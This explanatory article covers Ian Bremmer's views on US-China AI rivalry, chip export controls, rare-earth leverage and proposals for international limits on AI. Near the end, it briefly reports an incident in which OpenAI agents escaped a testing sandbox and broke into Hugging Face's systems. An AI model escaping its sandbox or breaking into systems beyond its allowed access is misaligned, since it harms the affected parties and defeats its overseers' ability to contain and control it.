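# Ian Bremmer on US-China AI competition, chips and the case for cooperation

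## Who is Ian Bremmer, and how does he describe the US-China AI race?

Ian Bremmer is an American political scientist who writes and broadcasts about world politics for business and general audiences. In 1998 he founded Eurasia Group, a New York firm that sells advice on political risk. He later founded GZERO Media, which publishes news and commentary on international affairs. Since 2022 he has followed the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductors, the chips AI runs on. He has criticised Washington for giving up its control over the most advanced chips, and argues that the two governments must agree on some limits to dangerous AI.

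Bremmer took his doctorate at Stanford and, by Eurasia Group's own account, founded the firm with $25,000. It now has eight offices, from Washington to Singapore. *Ian Bremmer*, a profile by Harvard's Belfer Center, where he is a senior fellow, lists eleven books, a column in *Time*, a teaching post at Columbia University and a weekly programme on US public television, *GZERO World*. He has a large audience, but he is a generalist rather than a specialist in chips or machine learning. His firm sells warnings about political trouble, so he has a commercial stake in the idea that such trouble is growing.

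His closest involvement in AI policy came at the United Nations. In October 2023 the Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI and gave it twelve months to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Bremmer was its rapporteur and sat on its executive committee. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside ministers and academics, including two scholars from Chinese institutions. According to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, so neither Bremmer nor those scholars spoke for a government. While the body was at work, *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, by Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues, called for new international structures and guardrails, meaning agreed limits and safeguards.

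Not everything on GZERO's website is a reliable guide to what Bremmer thinks. His signed columns and the transcripts of his speeches and videos give his own words. On many other pages, staff summarize a video in a paragraph or two and quote him for a sentence at most. The outlet also runs news articles that are not statements of his views. For example, GZERO Media's *What is the "AI race" anyway?* (2026) appeared under news analysis, not in his column.

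### A world without a leader, and companies that act like states

Bremmer's doubts about governing AI come from two ideas he developed before ChatGPT existed. The older is the G-Zero, a play on the G7 and G20 clubs of large economies. He introduced it with the economist Nouriel Roubini, and Eurasia Group's *Ian Bremmer and Nouriel Roubini explain why a "G-Zero World" means conflict* (2011) defines it as a world in which no country or bloc has both the leverage and the will to drive an international agenda. When critics at Davos complained that they offered no remedy, Bremmer answered that the G-Zero "isn't aspirational, it's analytic."

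His explanation of the vacuum has changed since 2011, when he and Roubini stressed that the United States lacked the resources to keep supplying what the whole world relied on, and that China had no interest in taking over. By January 2025, in *What happens when no one's in charge*, he was calling the United States the only nation powerful enough to lead and saying that it no longer wanted to. He thought China could not lead even if it tried, because it lacked legitimacy abroad, its economy was weak, and its leadership was absorbed in political control at home.

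If Bremmer is right, nobody can bring together the governments needed for AI rules or hold them to what they sign. He and his co-author Cliff Kupchan, Eurasia Group's chairman, ranked "AI unbound" eighth on their list of top risks for 2025. In *Ian Bremmer explains the 10 Top Risks of 2025*, Bremmer argued that the efforts of 2024 would not keep pace with the technology without strong backing from governments and companies, and that the lack of leadership made matters worse. He and Kupchan expected meaningful constraints to come only from hard limits on developers' data, computing power, energy or funding, not from AI safety policy.

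"Technopolar" is Bremmer's word for an order in which large technology companies hold powers that once belonged to states. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021), he explained that he had never said this of oil companies or banks because they operate on some government's territory and under its rules, whereas a technology company builds its own digital space, owns the data in it and decides what users may do there. As evidence, he pointed out that Facebook and Twitter removed a sitting president from their platforms after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while, as he saw it, every branch of government failed to act. He also credited Microsoft, rather than any government agency, with discovering the SolarWinds hack of American government networks. The security firm FireEye, another private company, had found it first.

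He also sorted the companies by their attitude to the state. Globalists, such as Apple, want governments to leave them alone, while national champions, such as Microsoft or China's Huawei, align themselves with their home government. Techno-utopians expect the state to fade away. He did not predict which model would win, but he said that if the national champions prevailed, there would be a technology cold war in which every other country had to align with Washington or Beijing.

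Bremmer thought AI strengthened the argument. Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023) presented AI as the force that would shape and speed up the technopolar order, and Bremmer developed the theme that autumn in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. Two years later, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer wrote that only a few companies have the data, computing power and talent to build advanced AI, and that any rules governments wrote for current models would be out of date before they took effect. By then he saw two poles, the United States, where a handful of companies and their owners were shaping public policy, and China, where technology companies served the Communist Party. He thought the two systems were converging in practice, since both put power and efficiency ahead of consent.

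Together, the two ideas suggest that an agreement between governments is unlikely and would not be enough by itself. Washington and Beijing would first have to want one, and Washington would then have to bind companies that have great influence over it.

Critics objected to the comparison between companies and countries, including in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, but Bremmer had conceded part of their point from the start. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer wrote that the servers, data centres, money and staff behind cyberspace all sit on some state's territory and under its laws. States therefore have levers if they choose to use them, and advanced AI chips turned out to be the strongest.

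### The chips, and what Washington restricted in 2022

Training a large AI model means doing an enormous number of simple calculations at once. Ordinary processors are badly suited to this, but advanced AI chips do many calculations in parallel. A data centre links thousands of these chips to work as one machine, so how fast they exchange data matters as well as how fast each one runs.

No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them but owns no factories, so TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. TSMC's most advanced production lines depend on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines for the finest patterns. American firms dominate chip-design software and supply other equipment that every advanced plant needs. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, also makes it hard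 for customers to leave, because those who switch to other chips must rebuild years of software. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration used these dependencies against China's AI industry. Its new export controls required a licence to sell China any chip that passed both the threshold of 300 trillion operations a second and that of 600 gigabytes a second for data links to other chips. Officials told sellers to expect refusal, so the requirement worked as a ban. It covered every buyer in the country, including American companies with data centres there. Because a chip had to pass both thresholds, China could still buy powerful processors meant for single machines such as games consoles.

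Chinese chip designers had struggled because customers preferred Nvidia, and CSIS pointed out that a ban on sales alone would hand them those customers. The administration therefore targeted the rest of the supply chain as well. It invoked the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology, so that a factory anywhere in the world risked losing its American equipment if it made high-end AI chips for a Chinese designer. It restricted the sale to China of equipment for making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below (smaller figures mean more advanced chips), and set similar limits for memory chips. It also restricted the components China might use to build such equipment itself. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of logic chips, had only that year begun mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel.

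Washington's chip controls covered commercial buyers because China's armed forces have access to the best civilian technology under a policy that Beijing calls military-civil fusion. Washington had tried a narrower approach in 2015, when it barred Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but shell companies kept buying the processors for them. CSIS described the broader controls as "strangling with an intent to kill." Bremmer later complained that Washington had loosened them.

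### From two separate leads to two AI strategies

In October 2024, two years after the rule, Bremmer gave his annual speech in Tokyo, *Ian Bremmer's State of the World 2024*. He said American companies led in AI thanks to venture capital, leading thinkers, research universities and a ready supply of the best chips. He said China led in what he called post-carbon energy: solar, wind and nuclear power, electric vehicles, batteries, and the critical minerals that go into them. He regarded AI and post-carbon energy as the two game-changing technologies for every country.

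Bremmer argued that the US and China were each keeping the other's best product from their own people. The US had put 100 percent tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and China would not allow in chatbots that might recount the history of Taiwan or of the Communist Party. He saw no reason for other countries to do the same. He expected them to buy Chinese cars and solar panels and sign deals for American AI, as he saw the Gulf states, Kenya and India starting to do. He therefore thought the world would not split into two blocs, and he called talk of a new cold war "overstated". Still, he said in the same speech that relations between the US and China were heading toward confrontation, at a managed pace.

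This speech also shows why the summaries on GZERO's site need careful reading. In the transcript, Bremmer says of Americans who refuse to work with China on clean energy, "if we don't, it's not going to stop them." GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer* page on the speech quotes this as "If we don't want to work with the Chinese, it won't stop them." The meaning is the same, but the staff also wrote that China's strength in clean energy "is compelling global alignment", whereas Bremmer argued that the two countries' leads together kept other countries from taking sides.

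The weak part of Bremmer's argument was his assumption that nobody outside China would pay for Chinese AI because censorship would make it less effective. A low price can outweigh that disadvantage. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* expects the lower cost of Chinese models to open developing economies to them and secure future revenue there. A government that buys both its solar panels and its AI from China has less need to stay on good terms with both the United States and China.

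By the following October, Bremmer no longer described AI as a field the United States had to itself. In *Ian Bremmer's State of the World 2025 speech*, again in Tokyo, he said that on AI the United States was "not the only game in town, but it's one of two". Two weeks earlier, in an episode of his video series *Ask Ian*, Bremmer (2025) had compared what the two countries want from the technology. He said American companies concentrate on foundational large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and want consumers to spend time with these products and the higher company valuations that come with success. China, he said, wants to use AI in core industries such as biotechnology and space, where it wants "more efficiency" and "better energy use".

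Most of that account comes from a staff summary, but a GZERO Media transcript from later the same month supports its main point. Bremmer was interviewing Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the AI companies, and asked why Harris had not begun with industrial uses of AI, "which is certainly what the Chinese are prioritizing." Harris drew the sharper contrast, between Western companies trying to build "a God in a box" and a China that wants AI in its factories and hospitals. Bremmer said that the United States pursues industrial AI too. In the *Ask Ian* episode, he worried about the American strategy's effect on the people who use AI products, and he called for far better regulation to protect their mental and emotional health.

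Other analysts see much the same division. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026) attributes American innovation mainly to private investment and Chinese innovation to state planning. It puts the United States ahead in large models and the software built around them, and China ahead in physical AI, which means robots and other machines. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against about 34,000 in the United States. But that figure measures automation, and an assembly-line robot may use little or no AI. The Council also cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that over 60 percent of the country's large manufacturers would have adopted AI in some form by the end of 2025, but "in some form" is a loose standard and the ministry has a stake in the result. The division is also one of emphasis, since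 Chinese companies such as DeepSeek train large general-purpose models too.

It is also unclear how far China chose its path. Brookings notes that Chinese policymakers now have reason to seek a self-reliant chip supply and to get more out of less computing power, but any country cut off from the best chips would have that reason, whatever it had originally planned. The answer affects how much the export controls can achieve. Factory applications run on smaller models, which the Council on Foreign Relations says do not need the immense computing power of Western chatbots. Losing access to Nvidia's best chips hurts Beijing comparatively little if it mainly wants these applications, but severely if it also wants models that match the best American ones.

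## What does Bremmer think of restricting chip sales to China?

Bremmer thinks advanced chips are the United States' strongest leverage over China's AI industry. In July 2025 he complained that Donald Trump had weakened that leverage after starting a trade fight that China was better placed to win. His initial view of the chip restrictions is less clear, because he was the interviewer when he discussed them on television a month after the 2022 rule came out.

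Bremmer's guest on *GZERO World* that November was David Sanger, who covers national security for the *New York Times*. According to the transcript published by SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, Bremmer told Sanger that the controls were "meant to contain" China's ability to develop a core component of its advanced technology, and that they changed the status quo "in a pretty significant way". "Contain" was a blunt word, since Biden's officials preferred to present the controls as a narrow security measure. Bremmer was describing the policy and did not tell Sanger whether he approved of it.

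Sanger more or less approved of the controls and was surprised only that Washington had taken so long. He compared them to "fingers in the dyke" because they would delay China by years, but Chinese engineers would eventually learn to make the smallest chips themselves. He worried that in the meantime Chinese leaders might decide the United States was bent on containing them and respond in another area, possibly militarily, and most obviously over Taiwan.

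Bremmer then pointed out that the United States does not make the best chips at home either, so one of its most important national security assets sits "100 miles away from mainland China." Sanger thought the plants that TSMC and Samsung were building in the American southwest would solve less than 5 percent of that problem. The dependence largely remains. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum of China specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor noted that American imports from Taiwan had recently overtaken those from China for the first time in decades, and argued that Trump could not downgrade support for the island without endangering American AI.

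Sanger was right to expect China to respond in another area. When the response came, in 2025, it concerned minerals.

### Minerals for chips

In a July 2025 column for GZERO Media, Bremmer answered a reader who asked why Trump was "suddenly giving away the chip store to China". He said Trump had overestimated his leverage. Early in 2025 Trump had raised tariffs until they amounted to a trade embargo, expecting Beijing to give in and sign a deal. Beijing instead imposed its own tariffs and, more importantly, restricted exports of critical minerals, including rare earths.

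These restrictions hurt because American manufacturers had no other suppliers. Computers, phones, car batteries, Patriot missiles and fighter jets all need minerals that China mines or processes. China dominates every stage of the supply chain because Western companies spent decades moving the work abroad and investing too little. Bremmer compared this mistake to Europe's reliance on Russian gas and oil. He thought the United States would need years to end its dependence, and at least five for the heavy rare earths. Although China had long dominated the supply, it had only recently become able to cut it off selectively. It previously had no effective licensing system for these exports, and Bremmer noted that it built one by copying the American controls on semiconductors.

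So Trump "had to cave", in Bremmer's words. In July Washington lifted its restrictions on chip-design software and on Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within American limits, but Washington had blocked it in April. Bremmer says the July decision followed a trade the two sides had reportedly agreed in London. He called lifting the restrictions "unilateral disarmament", an arms-control term for giving up a weapon while the other side keeps its own, because chips were "the biggest constraint" on China's ability to compete in AI. China had not formally eased its mineral restrictions, and it announced new controls on battery technology on the day Trump eased those on chips.

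"Unilateral disarmament" does not quite fit Bremmer's own account. If the two governments had agreed on a trade in London, the concession was unilateral only if China failed to deliver its half, which it could have done by approving more export licences under its existing rules. "Disarmament" also suggests a free choice. If Trump really had to give in, the mistake was starting a near-embargo in the spring without checking which side would run short first, and that mistake led to the chip sale.

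The US and China could each do the other serious harm, but China could do it sooner, and that probably decided the outcome. A factory without rare-earth magnets stops within weeks or months, while a Chinese AI company that cannot buy new chips keeps using its old ones and falls behind gradually.

Bremmer put the complaint more strongly in the video *The US, China, and the critical minerals question*, where he said, "This is giving away the store." He also reported that people in the American military-industrial complex were "horrified that the Chinese now no longer have a constraint". Their view, as he relayed it, was an exaggeration, because Nvidia's best chips and the equipment to make equally good ones were still off limits to China.

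The H20 was also of limited value. Trivium China (2025), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, considered it useless for training new models and good only for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Chips for inference are still useful because the newest models use a great deal of computation on each answer, but a company that wants to catch up with the American leaders also has to train new models.

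### The H200, and a buyer that held back

The larger concession came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) described it as Nvidia's second most powerful chip and reported that the American government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Trump said he would treat AMD, Intel and other firms the same way, but he did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Trivium judged the H200 "vastly superior" to the H20 and well suited to training and inference. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) put it at least a generation ahead of China's best technology.

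Bremmer's argument about the H20 applies more strongly to the H200, because his excuse for Trump had weakened. In July the United States needed minerals quickly. By December China had agreed to suspend its latest rare-earth restrictions for a year, as part of what Bremmer (2025) called a truce. The threat remained, and a president might sensibly make concessions to avert it, but the United States was now offering a much better chip under much less pressure.

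Beijing then showed little interest in buying. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 within weeks of its release, and Trivium predicted in December that the government would not let in H200s on a large scale, because Nvidia's return would slow the switch to Chinese chips. That prediction held at least until the following spring. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined the delegation at the last minute. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* still described H200 sales as a "high-profile impasse", and the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* reported that month that China was refusing even the Nvidia exports Washington had approved.

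Trump may have offered to give away the store, but China had bought few of the chips by May 2026, so Bremmer's metaphor fits poorly. It is less clear whether this weakens his underlying claim that a lack of chips holds China back, though a government whose AI companies were desperate for computing power might be expected to buy whatever it could.

### Are chips China's biggest constraint?

The best-known evidence against Bremmer's view came six months before his column. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, that the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost about $5.6 million. Many people reasoned that if a Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI with so few chips, the shortage could hardly be crippling.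 They concluded that the controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

The details are more favorable to Bremmer's view. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had made for China after the 2022 rule. To stay outside the rule's two thresholds, Nvidia kept the processing speed of its flagship H100 but slowed the links to other chips. Washington did not close the gap until October 2023. Because DeepSeek trained its model on powerful chips that the first controls allowed, its success is weak evidence of how a Chinese company would fare without them. The $5.6 million also left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would probably have agreed with Bremmer. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

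Another objection accepts that the shortage is real but holds that the controls will end it. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on developing better chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument for years. Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, quoted him as saying, "Export control was a failure". Huang has a financial interest in this view because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but CSIS, which does not sell chips, saw the same danger in 2022.

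Beijing's behaviour over the H200 supports part of Huang's argument. Chinese officials evidently want to protect a home market for Huawei and are willing to make their AI companies wait. But the same behaviour suggests that Huang's remedy is wrong. If Beijing turns away Nvidia's chips to protect Chinese ones, lifting the controls would not win back the customers he says Nvidia lost because of them. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, having made home-grown chips a national goal by 2015.

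Beijing's refusal does not necessarily mean that China has enough chips, either. ChinaTalk described Beijing as struggling with a shortage of computing power while it was turning Nvidia away. More likely, Chinese leaders would accept slower progress in AI now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. Bremmer's claim still holds, except that by 2026 the constraint was partly Beijing's own choice, so Washington could not remove it simply by selling more chips.

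### Pax Silica, and other countries' choices

Bremmer also supports American efforts to build supply chains with other countries. Pax Silica is a US initiative to strengthen the supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals. In a video of 17 August, Bremmer (2026) called it "good" and "overdue". His support fits his earlier concerns about relying on Taiwan for chips and on China for minerals, both of which the initiative addresses.

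Bremmer objected to making chip restrictions part of a wider choice between American and Chinese technology. He said many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and that Trump's policies "might not have staying power". A government that gives up Chinese suppliers to please this administration might find that the next administration wants something else. He also doubted that countries should treat AI as a zero-sum technology, given how fast it is changing and how uncertain its future is.

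This fits what he told his Tokyo audience in 2024, that other countries would buy from both sides and had no reason to pick one. It is harder to reconcile with his complaint about the H20, because controls on chips work only if third countries help. Chipmakers in Taiwan have to turn away Chinese designers, and data centre operators in Malaysia have to pay attention to who their customers are. A country that helps in these ways has at least partly picked a side, which Bremmer would rather it didn't have to do.

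### The November 2026 rule

Three months later, Nvidia was facing a public outcry over its links to China, partly over allegations that restricted chips were reaching Chinese buyers through other countries. In a GZERO news analysis, *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, Johnson (2026) described a thriving black market and counted roughly six smuggling cases brought by the US Justice Department, some of them against Nvidia's customers. In one, investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly stripped the Nvidia labels from $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and China. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be some 5,000 chips, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train V3. Local dealers who sell the chips within China break no Chinese law.

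Other Chinese companies rent access to American chips in data centres outside China instead of smuggling them in. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against such rentals in mid-November. According to BIS (2026), the aim was to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, the rule requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200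 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have totalled more than 32 million.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres linked to work as one. A Chinese company could presumably rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected places. That would be enough for inference, because separate machines can answer separate users, but training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The rule should therefore hamper training more than everyday use. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

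A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report the sales. The rule also formally repealed most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce the system, then left exporters without a clear replacement for eighteen months.

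Bremmer (2026) published *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He thought the administration wanted to calm the outcry and tighten weak controls without antagonizing China too much just before the talks. He expected both Trump and the next president to struggle to keep obstructing China's AI industry while improving relations with its government.

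The bureau's announcement supports his reading. Unusually, it credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads Trump's trade negotiations with Beijing. Because the Treasury has a truce to protect, it would have good reason to target data centres in Malaysia and leave the approved sales to China alone.

But a rule that is lenient towards China can still burden other countries. A data-centre company in Malaysia now needs US permission to have both American chips and large Chinese customers, and if refused, it must choose between them. It also needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. Bremmer warned in August that governments were wary of depending on the United States, and the rule gives the five countries on the list another reason to be.

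Whether the rule will work is also uncertain. The page for the CFR podcast *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* describes the rule as an attempt to close some of the gaps that China has exploited and notes that questions about enforcement remain. Much depends on what a seller knows about the final user, and smugglers willing to remove a shipment's labels will also lie about its destination.

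Huang resigned amid the controversy but was soon back in his job. In a 23 November video, *What Jensen Huang’s return means for Trump and China*, Bremmer (2026) called his return a win for Trump and for technology executives who want fewer restrictions. But he expected closer scrutiny of chip exports, the financial ties between those executives and the administration, and the security risks of giving China access to advanced AI. Ten days later, Huang answered questions about his company's chips in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

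## Why does Bremmer think rivals should agree on limits to AI?

Bremmer wants the United States and China to agree on limits because the worst uses of AI cross borders, and neither government can prevent them by regulating only its own companies. He made this case in 2023, two years before he criticised Washington for letting Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, and he has kept making it since.

Bremmer began with the risks of AI rather than with China. In a video of 5 June 2023 on the geopolitics of AI, he called himself an enthusiast and listed four dangers that he thought were getting too little money and attention (Bremmer, 2023). One was disinformation. He argued that if people can no longer tell a bot from a human, they can no longer tell truth from falsehood, which harms democracies and suits authoritarian governments. Another was proliferation. He estimated that about a hundred people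 had the knowledge and technology to deploy a smallpox virus, and he expected AI to sharply increase that number and the number who could write damaging malware.

He was less worried about workers losing their jobs. He expected AI to create or improve more jobs than it destroyed, but he thought displaced workers would turn against the political establishment unless governments retrained and supported them. He worried most that people, especially young ones, would replace human relationships with AI ones. He called this real-time experimentation on human beings and said nobody would accept it with a new vaccine.

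Bremmer did not mention China or a race between countries. A government could tackle most of the risks on his list at home, by requiring labels on AI-generated content, paying for retraining or restricting chatbots for children. Proliferation is the exception, because a virus or piece of malware made in one country can do damage in another, and this risk became the core of his case for talking to Beijing.

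### What "The AI Power Paradox" proposed

Ten weeks later, the rivalry with China was central to his argument. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wrote that Washington and Beijing each feared the other gaining an edge more than any "theoretical risk" from the technology. Both were therefore speeding up, and both would regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament". Bremmer and Suleyman thought this view overestimated governments' control of the technology, because outside China a handful of companies controlled it. Two years later Bremmer himself used the phrase "unilateral disarmament" to complain about the H20 chip.

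They argued that China has to take part because AI rules must be "impermeable". With climate change, every country's cut in emissions helps a little, but they argued that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, since a single "breakout" model could do enormous damage. Rules would have to reach everyone, and be easy to join and hard to leave. That standard is probably too strict. International efforts failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea from building nuclear weapons, yet only nine countries have them, and few people would call those efforts worthless. An agreement that only delayed the spread of dangerous models would also be worth having.

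Bremmer and Suleyman wanted at least three new institutions. A scientific panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would establish the facts. A Geotechnology Stability Board would respond to AI emergencies, much as the Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators to watch for threats to the financial system. A third would manage tension among the major AI powers, especially the United States and China. Companies would attend the summits and sign the agreements, but states would keep the final veto. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, at the time, so he had a stake in what role companies were given.

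The essay's main suggestion for Washington and Beijing was "guardrails proposed and policed by a third party". Bremmer and Suleyman did not say who the third party might be. The role is especially hard to fill in Bremmer's G-Zero world because the rules would bind its two strongest countries.

They wrote that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons was "ever more out of date", because AI is far easier to develop, steal and copy than a warhead, and because private companies control it. Yet later in the same essay they suggested applying the monitoring and verification methods of arms control to advanced semiconductors and data centres. They also credited the regulation of "key chokepoints" with helping to contain the Cold War arms race.

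A trained model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate, but the chips that train it are expensive physical objects from a few factories. They sit in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could in principle count them as they once counted missiles. Bremmer himself called the proposal an "arms control-style mechanism" in *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?*, his GZERO Media column on the essay.

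The same distinction appears in their discussion of chip controls. They judged Washington far more successful than Beijing at denying its rival what it needed for the next breakthroughs, and they thought the best point to intervene was sometimes the sale of advanced chips. But they thought governments could do little to stop a model from spreading once it was trained, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. They did not suggest easing the controls in return for Chinese cooperation or discuss whether the controls might discourage Beijing from cooperating.

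They also wanted the rivals to build safety constraints into open-source models, for example to limit how far a model can instruct users in making chemical or biological weapons. The rivals would act together against proliferation, with "interventionist cybertools" if necessary, which presumably means hacking whoever is spreading a dangerous model. The stability board would also have the authority to take down such a model. All of this would have to happen early, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a user who has the model's parameters can often train the safety constraints away at little cost.

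Bremmer and Suleyman thought the American and Chinese governments had a shared reason to agree on limits, since both would want to keep powerful AI systems from people who could threaten the authority of states. In a video also called *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer added two precedents. Americans, Chinese and Europeans work together in the institutions that govern global finance because they all need the system to keep working. The Americans and Soviets also discussed their weapons, and which ones were too dangerous to develop, "even though we hated each other".

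Bremmer admitted that cooperation with China looked like the hardest part to arrange, since the two sides were not even holding high-level talks on defence. He did not think anyone could set it up at once, but he wanted leaders of governments and companies to start talking so that they would have a "toolkit" ready when the first crises came. The Cold War offers only limited encouragement, because Washington and Moscow did not set up their hotline until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them that they needed one.

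### Zero trust and a shared interest

By 2026, Bremmer had become more pessimistic about the politics. In his June column *The key forces now shaping markets and geopolitics*, Bremmer (2026) wrote that worsening relations among the major governments would leave AI with "virtually no effective regulation". He saw an arms race among companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as well as between the United States and China. An agreement between the two governments would therefore not remove the pressure to hurry, because each company would still fear the others.

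He nonetheless thought the practical case for an agreement had grown stronger, partly because Chinese AI had spread. In 2024 he had assumed that censorship would deter foreign customers. But in a video of 21 July 2026, summarized in GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), he said start-ups already used Chinese models widely because they were cheaper and increasingly competitive. He concluded that regulation by one country would not work: "It can't just be the US government."

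Suppose Congress required every American developer to make its models refuse to help with biological weapons. A user who wanted such help could turn to a Chinese model, which the law would not cover. If that model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the user could run it on private machines where no company would see the requests. The American rules would still delay the risk, though they would not contain it. As long as the strongest models are American, new dangerous abilities would appear first in models covered by the rules, and the rules would hold until a Chinese developer matched those abilities.

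At the Munich Security Conference in February, Bremmer said there was "literally zero trust" between the US and Chinese governments on AI (GZERO Media, 2026). In June, according to GZERO Media's *US-China cooperation falls short on Russia-Ukraine war and AI* (2026), he argued that cooperation does not require trust, only a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe. That wording is a staff paraphrase, but the idea matches what he had said about the Soviets three years earlier. The dangers he had in mind were weaknesses in computer networks, advanced weapons and the possible development of bioweapons, and he said the Americans and Chinese "should be talking about more than they are".

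This answer works for some kinds of agreement. Trust matters when one side could gain by secretly breaking a promise. If a government would harm itself by breaking the promise, the other side can rely on its self-interest. China has no use for an open-weight model that strangers could use to learn how to make a pandemic virus, since the virus would reach Chinese cities too. Beijing would want safeguards against that even if it believed nothing Washington said. A promise to stop training more powerful models does require trust. Each government might prefer that both stop, but each would do better still if only the other did, and a shared fear of catastrophe does not remove the temptation to cheat.

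In July, Bremmer asked governments to monitor AI, communicate potential threats and prevent harmful uses. Preventing harmful uses is the easiest, because each government can act against criminals and terrorists on its own territory for its own reasons. Communicating threats is harder. A government that tells a rival about a dangerous flaw in widely used software may help that rival break into its networks, and intelligence agencies often keep such flaws secret so that they can use them. Monitoring is harder still if it means letting a rival inspect one's data centres. Bremmer compared the task to controlling nuclear weapons and managing financial crises, but regulators in a banking crisis do not usually fear that the information they share will help another country's army.

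### His move towards slowing down

In 2023 Bremmer was wary of a pause in AI development. He and Suleyman titled one section of their essay "Too powerful to pause" and warned that constraining AI as tightly as possible would mean giving up its benefits. By the end of August 2026 he had moved towards those who want development slowed. GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026) reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies, and figures such as Bill Gates, had urged the American government to slow AI development. "I'm increasingly convinced that they are right," Bremmer said, "but that doesn't mean it's going to happen."

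Bremmer gave the example of a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He connected it to the "paperclip problem", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a single goal so relentlessly that it causes disaster without intending harm. He doubted that AI development would slow, because politicians lacked expertise, companies were unwilling to regulate themselves and China showed no sign of pausing.

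Predictions of disaster became front-page news soon afterwards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Bremmer addressed these predictions on 16 September in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (2026), whose full headline adds that the answer depends on whom you ask, and when.

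Two days later he presented a video explainer on the same subject. According to the summary in GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), AI is unlikely to end the world by itself, and the greater danger may be that it helps people start a disaster they then cannot stop. He made a very similar argument in his 2023 column, calling human misuse "the real catastrophic threat" and runaway AI speculative. So the Hugging Face incident seems to have changed his view of how fast development should go more than his view of the main danger.

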